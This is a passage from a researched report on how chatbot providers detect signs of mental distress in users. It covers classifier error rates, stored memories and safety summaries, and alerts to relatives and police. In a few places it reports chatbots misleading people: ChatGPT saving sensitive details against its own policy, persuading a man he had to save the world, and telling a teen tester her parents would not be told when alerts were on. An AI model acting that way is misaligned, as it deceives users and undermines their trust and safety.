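| Clinically diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

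The score is how often the model ranks a person with the label above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model with the highest score on its own data had the lowest score on patients. It had learned to associate words such as "mental" and "health" with the label, and it wrongly flagged a healthy person who joked that they used their phone in day mode because they were mentally ill. Another model missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

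The final test included only 29 people, so the exact scores are unreliable. Some of the drop may also reflect a change of platform, since the first three models were trained on Twitter posts and nearly all the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. But those problems alone probably don't explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.20. People who follow a schizophrenia charity include relatives, clinicians and campaigners, so a model trained on them can learn to recognize an interest in mental health rather than schizophrenia itself.

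*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) notes that most earlier reviews of depression detection often included studies with weak labels, which made the reviews' results less reliable.

### Language, race and culture

A classifier can also work well for one group and badly for another. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 Americans who shared their Facebook posts and filled in a depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were White, matched by age and gender.

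Psychologists have long linked depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Rai and colleagues found that link among White participants but not among Black participants. The predictions of a model trained on White participants' posts had a correlation of 0.39 with White participants' questionnaire scores, but only 0.13 with Black participants' scores. A lack of Black participants in the training data didn't explain the gap, because a model trained only on Black participants' posts still had a correlation of 0.13 for Black participants and a higher one, 0.20, for White participants.

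The cause is uncertain. In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued that the setting may explain the result, because Facebook posts are public and Black users may have particular reasons to keep signs of mental illness out of them. He added that newer language models have learned from far more text, and that people may tell chatbots more because they expect less judgment. In Gupta's Science News article, *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, the psychologist Ryan Boyd suggested that the questionnaire itself may measure depression less well in some groups, such as Black men, in which case the scores the model was meant to predict were faulty.

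De Freitas's argument is a good reason not to assume that chatbot classifiers have the same weakness, but it isn't evidence that they lack it. A provider could check by comparing error rates across groups, though it would need to know or infer its users' race, which creates another sensitive record.

*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person singular pronouns weren't an important sign of depression on the social network Weibo. Depressed users there often left out the subject of a sentence, and Chinese speakers can also use "I" to show closeness to the person they're talking to. A rule about pronouns that works in English may therefore be of little use for a chatbot's users in China.

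### Tests of language models

Most of those studies relied on word and topic counts. Modern language models can use context, so they should be better at telling a joke from a threat. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they do well on clear cases but are still unreliable on ambiguous ones.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on 122 diary transcripts. With detailed instructions, the models scored between 0.84 and 0.87 for detecting whether a delusion was present, on a scale that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They did worse at naming the type of delusion. When they were given only the category names, between 52% and 60% of their labels were right. Adding definitions, examples and rules about what not to label raised this to between 67% and 75%.

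A majority vote among the three models was no better at detecting delusions than the best single model, and discussion between two of them sometimes made the results worse. In one transcript, a speaker felt that people were looking them up online for things to use against them, but recognized that such thoughts could be irrational. One model correctly identified a persecutory belief, then dropped that label after the other responded that a person with doubts can't have a delusion. Since every participant had persecutory thoughts, the study shows little about how often the models would raise false alarms among the general public.

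Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, studied a more mixed set of texts, 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. A small language model checked each passage five times for evidence of mental ill health and three other problems, and a human reviewer checked 250 passages. The reviewer agreed with 126 of the model's 131 findings of no mental ill health and all 57 findings of strong evidence, but with nine of its 62 "uncertain" labels. The model sometimes overstated the evidence, for example by treating hospital visits as signs of mental illness, and sometimes understated it.

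The model initially labelled 29.4% of incidents as showing signs of mental ill health. Correction lowered that estimate to 22.9% (plausible range 19.4% to 26.7%). For homelessness, which was rarer, the estimate fell from 9.7% to 2.9%. Relins and Birks concluded that the corrected estimates were defensible for the whole set of incidents, but that nobody should trust the label on any single one. They used a small model and one reviewer, and a larger model might make fewer mistakes. Police logs also differ from private chats because officers and call handlers write them about other people.

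A stronger model still made many errors in Wang and colleagues' simulated chats. GPT-5.4's first guess at a user's level of psychological distress, from three options, was right 64.8% of the time, and its first guess at the severity of depression was right 72.8% of the time. Both results are much better than chance, but real users say less about their symptoms and may be harder to judge.

Pooled results are difficult to apply to a chatbot. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* combined eight studies of screening and diagnosis, which didn't test ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. It estimated a sensitivity of 83% (plausible range 38% to 97%) and a specificity of 77% for GPT-4, an older model. No provider would use such a classifier on all its traffic, but at that specificity, a chatbot with 800 million users would wrongly flag about 184 million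 of them.

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found an average precision of 78% and recall of 76%. The precision would be lower in a population with less depression. If half the people in a study were depressed, these averages would imply a specificity of about 79%. Among users of whom 5% were depressed, a classifier with that recall and specificity would be right about only 16% of the people it flagged.

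Prediction is harder than detection. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviewed 53 studies of software that predicts suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Among people who had neither outcome, the software correctly left 91% to 95% unflagged. But in populations where these outcomes were rare, only about one in 1,000 people it flagged would go on to have one.

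### Counting people and judging one person

When flags are used to count cases, false flags and missed cases can cancel out. In the hypothetical example, a specificity of about 99.985% would produce 120,000 false flags, matching the number of missed cases. The total of 1.2 million would be correct, even though one in ten flags would be on the wrong person.

A count is misleading if false alarms outnumber missed cases, or the reverse, and nobody has measured the difference. Changes in the error rate can also distort trends. If a software update raised the false-alarm rate by 0.05 percentage points, a reported rate of 0.15% would become about 0.20% even though nobody's mental state had changed. Pinterest therefore treats sudden increases as suspect. Its team reruns the labeling on the same content and has specialists check the items that most influenced the result. OpenAI has warned that its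 future measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

Correcting the total doesn't help the company make a decision about one person. At 99.9% specificity, the company could use the formula to calculate that about 799,000 of its 1.88 million flags were false, but not to identify which ones. Individual users are affected by the chance that a flag is right and the chance that the classifier detects someone in danger. Both can be much lower for novelists, for people who only hint at their distress, or for a group whose language the classifier handles poorly, even if the average looks good.

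The precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. Showing a helpline banner to a novelist by mistake does little harm, so a provider could reasonably show the banner even if most flags were wrong, in order to miss fewer people in danger. It would need much stronger evidence before contacting a relative or the police.

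## Records kept about individual users

A mistaken note about a user can stay with the account and affect the chatbot's replies weeks later, in a conversation about something else, whereas a mistaken helpline banner disappears when the user closes the chat. Besides the chats themselves, OpenAI can hold at least four kinds of record about a ChatGPT user. The table gives the rules for each, drawn from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and its other help articles and announcements.

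| Record | What it contains | What uses it | How long it lasts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | A detail the user asked ChatGPT to remember, or one it saved as useful | ChatGPT, in later chats | Until the user deletes it, plus up to 30 days in logs | Read and delete each item |
| Memory drawn from past chats | A changing overview of the user's life, work and preferences | ChatGPT, in later chats | Until ChatGPT revises it, or up to 30 days after the user turns the feature off | Read, correct and delete a summary that may leave details out |
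| Safety summary | Facts from earlier chats that bear on suicide, self-harm or harm to others | ChatGPT, when a later chat raises a serious concern | A "limited time" that OpenAI hasn't specified | OpenAI describes no way to read it or turn it off |
| Predicted age | Under 18, or 18 and over | Software that applies protections for teenagers | Until the prediction changes or the user proves their age | See the category and contest it |

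### Saved memories

A saved memory is a short statement, such as "User is vegetarian", that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. ChatGPT stores it separately from the conversation it came from, so if the woman with the secret mission deleted her five late-night chats, a saved memory about the mission could remain. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to.

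*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM Web Conference, compared that policy with what ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. These users requested their histories under European law, which lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated them to the researchers. They were among the 300 donors described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), and each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of the 80.

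The researchers treated an entry as the user's choice if the message before it contained a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that". Only 84 entries, or 4%, met this condition, and they attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. A search like this can miss requests in other words or other languages, and most of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got a similar result from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in four languages and allowed for misspellings, and ChatGPT had still created over 95% of entries without a request. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted, so this doesn't in itself breach the company's rules.

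Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the entries by content. It classified 28% as containing personal data as European law defines it. That definition covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include nearly every entry on a named account, so GPT-4o evidently applied it more narrowly. Most of the entries it flagged contained names or details of someone's economic, social or cultural identity.

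GPT-4o classified 7% of entries, about 144, as special category data, which the law protects more strictly. Most of those concerned health. Users had asked for only 84 entries of any kind, so even if all 84 were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries were unrequested, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable, though. On a sample of 100 entries, two researchers agreed with each other on these legal categories 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

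The study's most quoted finding is that 52% of entries contained psychological information. The researchers counted an entry if it fitted any of seven categories borrowed from psychology: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of non-literal language. One such entry recorded that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was, and another that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. Desires appeared in 73% of these entries and emotions in 14%, so only about 7% of all entries described how a user felt. People agreed with GPT-4o much more often on these categories, about 93% of the time.

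Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) quoted a post on X that overstated a study's findings, claiming that researchers had caught ChatGPT secretly writing a psychological profile of every user. Garimella's separate analysis of 12,112 memories from 766 people, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that all but a small fraction were mundane.

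### How faithful the memories are

Dash and colleagues also reported that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had written. They measured this by the share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy, because a memory can reuse a user's words and still contradict them. For example, the memory "User is depressed" shares the word "depressed" with the message "I'm not depressed, just tired".

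A better measure came from asking GPT-4o whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That guess is reasonable, and harmless if wrong. A similar guess would matter more if someone asked about the side effects of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, on behalf of a brother, and ChatGPT saved that the user had the disorder.

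Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memories tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. For example, a user might write "I haven't slept for two nights and my thoughts are racing," and the memory might read "User has bipolar disorder." That memory omits how long the symptoms lasted, has no date and doesn't show who made the diagnosis. The researchers used one language model to judge both the chats and the memories, so the model's own tendency to label text as diagnostic may have affected the result.

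### Summaries of past chats

Both studies examined saved memories, and OpenAI has since changed how memory works. In April 2025 it had already added a background process, called "dreaming", that draws on past chats without waiting for a request. In 2026, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it introduced a much more capable version that keeps rewriting a broad overview of the user, although some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. The 96% and 52% figures therefore describe the old list, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have measured the new overview in the same way.

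One aim of the change was to stop memories from becoming outdated. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. This improves on a list that stays the same until someone edits it, but a manic episode, unlike a trip, has no scheduled end. If the woman never mentions her mission again, she may have recovered, be too embarrassed to bring it up, or have learned to hide it from the chatbot.

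Users could read the old list item by item, but the new memory page shows a high-level summary, which OpenAI acknowledges may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A user can select "Don't mention this again", but this only makes ChatGPT less likely to raise the subject and doesn't delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user may have to delete the memory, the chat, any file that contains it and the entry in the summary, and disconnect any linked app where it appears, such as Gmail.

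Companies have a reason to hide unflattering conclusions about their users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Mikhail Parakhin's recollection of adding memory to Microsoft's Bing. The team first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team "had to hide it". This is one executive's brief remark about another product, but it suggests that a company may be least willing to show people the entries they most want to dispute.

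### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes meant to catch dangers that emerge only across separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context it should include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Racing thoughts and belief in a secret mission would not qualify for a note on their own. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

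In tests that imitated high-risk situations across several chats, the default model's rate of safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 39% improvement could be a rise from 20% to about 28% or from 70% to about 97%, which would leave users with very different levels of protection.

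Turning off memory does not stop ChatGPT from using this context. Opening a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history, does not stop it either, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. There is a good case for this, since someone planning to hurt another person could otherwise turn the protection off, and someone in crisis may have turned memory off months earlier for unrelated reasons. But a user who has refused every form of personalization may still have a note on record about a time when she was in crisis, and OpenAI describes no way for her to read it.

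In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concluded that they were "generally accurate". If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that five in six were perfect and one in six was completely wrong. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without the spread of scores.

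A note can also mislead even if every word is true. Suppose a nurse who writes crime novels asks about a fatal overdose for a plot, and the note records the question but leaves out the novel. A week later, she asks how much of the same drug her elderly father can safely take. ChatGPT may withhold the answer and offer a helpline. She doesn't know why, and if she rephrases the question, her persistence may look like another warning sign. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a frightened user takes back a suicidal remark and the note records the remark as a joke, ChatGPT may be less careful the next time.

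Mistakes could also spread from one note to the next. Dash and colleagues saw signs that earlier saved memories had influenced later ones. OpenAI hasn't said whether the model that writes safety summaries reads previous ones. If it does, it could repeat an early error in later summaries and make the error seem better supported than it is.

OpenAI checked whether the notes made everyday conversations worse, and users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but the announcement doesn't report any test in which the note was false.

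### Predicted age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT on January 20, 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). Age isn't a mental state, but the company infers it in much the same way. Its model uses the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their patterns of use over time, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, and OpenAI shows no ads in the account.

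An age prediction is much easier to challenge than a safety summary. When a new prediction moves an account out of the adult version, the user receives an email, and the account settings show the category. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* tells adults whose accounts have been moved to prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Correcting a guess this way requires giving another company a more sensitive piece of evidence, though a user can also keep the teen protections and provide nothing.

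The same approach wouldn't work for a label such as "possible mania". Age is a definite fact, and most adults have a document that states it. No document proves that someone isn't manic, and a letter from a psychiatrist would reveal far more about the person than the label did.

The signals a provider collects to predict age are also available for other inferences. For example, a habit of writing at four in the morning may help to estimate whether someone is a teenager. Sehgal and colleagues found that the same habit was slightly more common among people with symptoms of depression. Nothing suggests that OpenAI uses its age signals to infer mental health, but it could try to do so without collecting new data.

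### Flags that outlast the conversation

Companies keep some records mainly to enforce their rules. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Keeping records this long can help the company recognize someone who returns to the same kind of abuse years later. A person who confides suicidal thoughts hasn't necessarily violated any policy, so these retention periods may not apply to scores from Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier.

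Because the two retention periods differ, the company could hold a score for up to five years without the conversation that produced it. This is a problem if the score is wrong, because a reviewer could see that a classifier had rated a chat as dangerous but could no longer check whether the user was making a threat or writing a scene for a play.

### Why removing names isn't enough

Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy the company holds. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives 30 days as the usual limit for erasing a deleted chat, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats that the company has already "de-identified" and separated from the account. The last exception is harmless only if nobody can work out who wrote the chat.

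The simulated conversations that Wang and colleagues studied show how much a chat may reveal about a user after the name is removed. The researchers distinguish disclosure, meaning what a person communicates, from exposure, meaning what someone else can correctly infer from it. They counted a fact as disclosed when the model reading the chat found enough evidence to guess at it, so "I'm a nurse" and "my shift on the ward ran late" would both disclose an occupation. They counted it as exposed when the guess was right. The chance that a chat exposes a fact is therefore the disclosure rate multiplied by the accuracy of the guesses. For occupation, the model found enough evidence in 45% of chats and its first guess was right in 64.8% of those, so the exposure rate was 29%. For past or current mental health conditions, it was 92.5%.

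Given three guesses at each of six sensitive mental health facts, the model correctly inferred at least one fact from 239 of the 240 chats and all six from 45% of them. Allowing three guesses inflates these figures, especially for the user's level of distress, which had only three possible values.

However, the simulation probably understates how easily chats can identify people. The simulated chats revealed the person's age in 47% of cases and their sex in 25%, compared with 88% and 86% in real counseling transcripts. Real people mention a husband, a school or a birthday without thinking of it as personal information.

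In the most revealing chat, the model correctly guessed 15 of 21 facts about the user, with up to three guesses for each. Those 15 facts described a married 43-year-old woman who had a master's degree and a child at home, and who diagnosed or treated patients in a hospital. She had anxiety and depression, and had received counseling in the past year but was no longer receiving it. The profile didn't include her name, address or employer.

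Suppose a reader also learns that she lives in a city with 7,000 women aged 43. If one in 30 does this kind of work, about 230 remain. If half of those are married with a child at home, about 115 remain, and if one in five of those had counseling in the past year, about 23. One more detail, such as a night shift on the date of her sister's wedding, could let a colleague or former husband recognize her. A single chat may not reveal the city, and the model could work out even the region of the country in only one of the 240 chats. The city is much more likely to come up over months of conversations.

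Automatic redaction can miss such details because none of them is an identifier by itself. Zaman and Hoque's data had already passed through software that replaced names, places and phone numbers with general labels. The model they used for their audit still rated 3.62% of conversations as high to extreme privacy risks, citing stigmatized conditions, direct identifiers and precise locations. Either the software had missed some identifiers or the labels left in their place affected the model's ratings. The researchers did not try to identify anyone, so the figure isn't a rate of successful identification.

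Removing names protects users from an employee who glances at a transcript, and it makes a large collection harder to search for a particular person. It offers much less protection against someone who knows the user and reads closely. A list of memories makes the user easier for that reader to identify, because it collects facts from a year of chats into a page of short statements. Once a company has unlinked a chat from an account, it may also be unable to find the chat when the user asks for a copy or wants it deleted.

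## What happens after a conversation is flagged

Once a classifier has flagged a conversation, the provider can either involve other people or have the chatbot answer more carefully. The table lists OpenAI's options for ChatGPT, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Who else learns about the conversation | What a mistaken flag may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | Nobody | A patronizing or unhelpful answer |
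| Crisis line | Nobody, unless the user calls | A message to ignore |
| Switch to another model | Nobody | A sudden change of tone |
| Human review | Reviewers working for the company | A stranger reads a private chat |
| Message to a chosen contact | One adult the user nominated | An awkward or painful conversation |
| Alert to parents | A parent with a linked account | Conflict at home, or danger if the parent is abusive |
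| Report to police | Officers, and perhaps family and neighbors | A frightening visit or an investigation |

People may rank these differently. Someone might mind a call from her sister less than a stranger reading months of her chats.

### Replies, crisis lines and model switching

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to respond with empathy to messages about self-harm and not to give instructions for it. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that a classifier flags as going against this training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. It also trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

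A helpline message leaves it to the user to seek help, and Platformer pointed out that users can easily ignore a phone number. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone else, and it is unclear whether she ever called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected with someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

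OpenAI (2025) also described a "real-time router" that sends sensitive conversations to a different model. This lets the company use a more careful model only where it seems necessary. A mistaken switch does little harm, although it may upset a user who is attached to one model.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested how well ChatGPT's replies work for teenagers by sending the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch, from accounts registered to 13-year-olds (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource.

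| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Much of the drop in replies naming a hotline came from prompts about depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a parent or a doctor may be a better suggestion for a depressed teenager who isn't suicidal. The drop from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm is harder to defend.

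ChatGPT also mostly stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to the 201 prompts included a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain, but afterward only 13% did. Without asking, a chatbot often can't tell whether the danger is immediate. The teen settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

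Too many referrals can also be a problem, because a teenager who sees them constantly may stop reading them. The experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them.

Other companies' chatbots have related weaknesses. Anthropic's helpline banner covers only suicide and self-harm. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, compared ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. It found that the companies had improved their handling of explicit suicide and self-harm content, but that all four chatbots consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions that affect young people.

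### Human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when the company's systems flag an account or conversation for a possible rule violation. A trained reviewer examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI can then ban the account and any others the user holds, and the user can appeal.

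Reviewers can catch mistakes that software misses. A person who reads the whole chat will probably see that the novelist is writing a novel. But that means reading much more of her private writing than the few lines that caused the mistake. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality.

The company also needs enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

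If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning or intent, that would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. A small team can therefore look only at the cases that software ranks as most serious, or at users who have signed up for some kind of alert.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that no person ever intervened. OpenAI responded that the complaint quoted selective portions of his chats that needed more context. If the numbers are right, a reviewer who checked only messages scored above 90% would have had 23 to read. The flags began in late 2024, before OpenAI's investigators were looking for self-harm, so the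 company may have had the scores but no one whose job was to act on them.

Asking for help directly doesn't always work either. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had to save the world, reported his experience to OpenAI and received generic replies, according to Fortune (2025).

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. So someone may read about a user's despair without having any role in responding to it.

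### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user nominate one other adult whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in danger. The user nominates the contact in ChatGPT's settings. The nominee then receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can nominate someone else. The user can remove the contact at any time, and contacts can also remove themselves.

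Some months later, he writes about killing himself. If OpenAI's software detects a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells him that the company may notify his sister. It also encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to start the conversation.

A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI tries to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers also see signs of a serious concern, OpenAI sends his sister a short message by email, by text or in the app. In it, OpenAI tells her that he mentioned self-harm in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check in with him and links to expert advice on how to do that. The message contains no transcript or details of the chat.

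The man has a say at two points, when he signs up and when ChatGPT warns him. After the warning, he can call his sister first or explain that he was quoting a song. He can also remove her from his settings, but OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether that would stop a message already under review.

Leaving out the transcript protects his privacy, but his sister can't tell whether he made a bleak remark or described a plan for that night. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. An hour is fast for a human review but may be too slow in an emergency, and his sister may not see a message sent at four in the morning until she wakes up.

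### Who signs up

Trusted Contact does nothing for people who haven't set it up, and many may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked with her editor and several other ChatGPT users in September, and none had received any notice of it. A colleague who created a new account saw no mention of the feature while signing up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it.

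OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations, which may explain the wrong answer. In written chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature if it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR found that a new user can easily miss the feature, but it checked only a handful of accounts, so it couldn't determine how many users know about it.

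Wilcox told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer Trusted Contact to everyone before an emergency. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps fairly simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. In focus groups she had held, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

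Those people were already in peer support groups, though, and were used to telling others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, thinks people who have never told anyone may be less willing to name a contact. Many suicidal people believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Trusted Contact may therefore be most useful to people who already have someone to talk to.

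### Alerts to parents

Parents can also receive alerts if they link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. OpenAI introduced these links in September 2025 and added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. The company told Engadget for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified. It aims to notify parents within an hour of the message. Parents don't get access to the conversation.

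In Common Sense Media's November 2025 tests, the alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive. Sometimes no alert came, even after testers explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's report, published in October 2026, included a new experiment. Testers created more than a dozen free teen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before starting. They played four invented teenagers: one was suicidal, one harmed herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers received no alerts even though every conversation included explicit disclosures.

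The institute did receive four alerts during its broader tests, which ran for weeks on two other accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before the August launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

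Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, and no more arrived while testers kept writing about the same subjects. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and added this to a help article. The institute checked and found that some of its test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but didn't report how many accounts fell into each group.

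OpenAI's reply weakens the experiment, though it probably doesn't explain every missing alert. It also shows that a parent who links the accounts during a frightening evening may get no alerts until the middle of the night.

The institute's explanation is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. The accounts that produced alerts were older, and testers had sent them far more prompts, so the testers had many more chances to trigger an alert. One alert referred to "a prompt from your child", which suggests a single message may have triggered it. In a better test, the invented teenager would disclose a crisis for the first time on an account that had months of homework chats and had been linked to a parent for at least a week. If no alert arrived, the waiting period couldn't be the reason.

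The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). It showed OpenAI a draft for factual review but kept control over its findings.

For comparison, the institute tested AI mental health apps for teenagers. On these apps, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such apps have an easier task because they serve fewer people, among whom distress is probably more common.

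Many families won't receive alerts because they haven't linked their accounts. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use such controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time or register as an adult. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT didn't apply teen protections to accounts registered to 19-year-olds, even when testers wrote that they were 13.

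Parents who do link their accounts may trust the alerts too much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that parents will take OpenAI's announcements to mean that the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). A parent who believes that may assume their child is fine because no alert has come.

Teenagers can be misled too. ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and parental notifications were on. Even if the chatbot doesn't send the alerts itself, a teenager would reasonably take this to mean that her parents wouldn't find out. Adults with a Trusted Contact, by contrast, get a warning before a message goes out.

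### Reports to police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might refer a user to police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for people's privacy.

The company soon considered exceptions for young people. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said the company might alert authorities when young users confide suicidal intentions, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*. Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control* reported that OpenAI also planned to involve police in rare emergencies if it couldn't reach a teenager's parents.

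OpenAI has faced criticism after shootings for not reporting users to police. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI wrote that it notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Investigators first assess the danger using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a user may be planning violence without mentioning the target, means and time.

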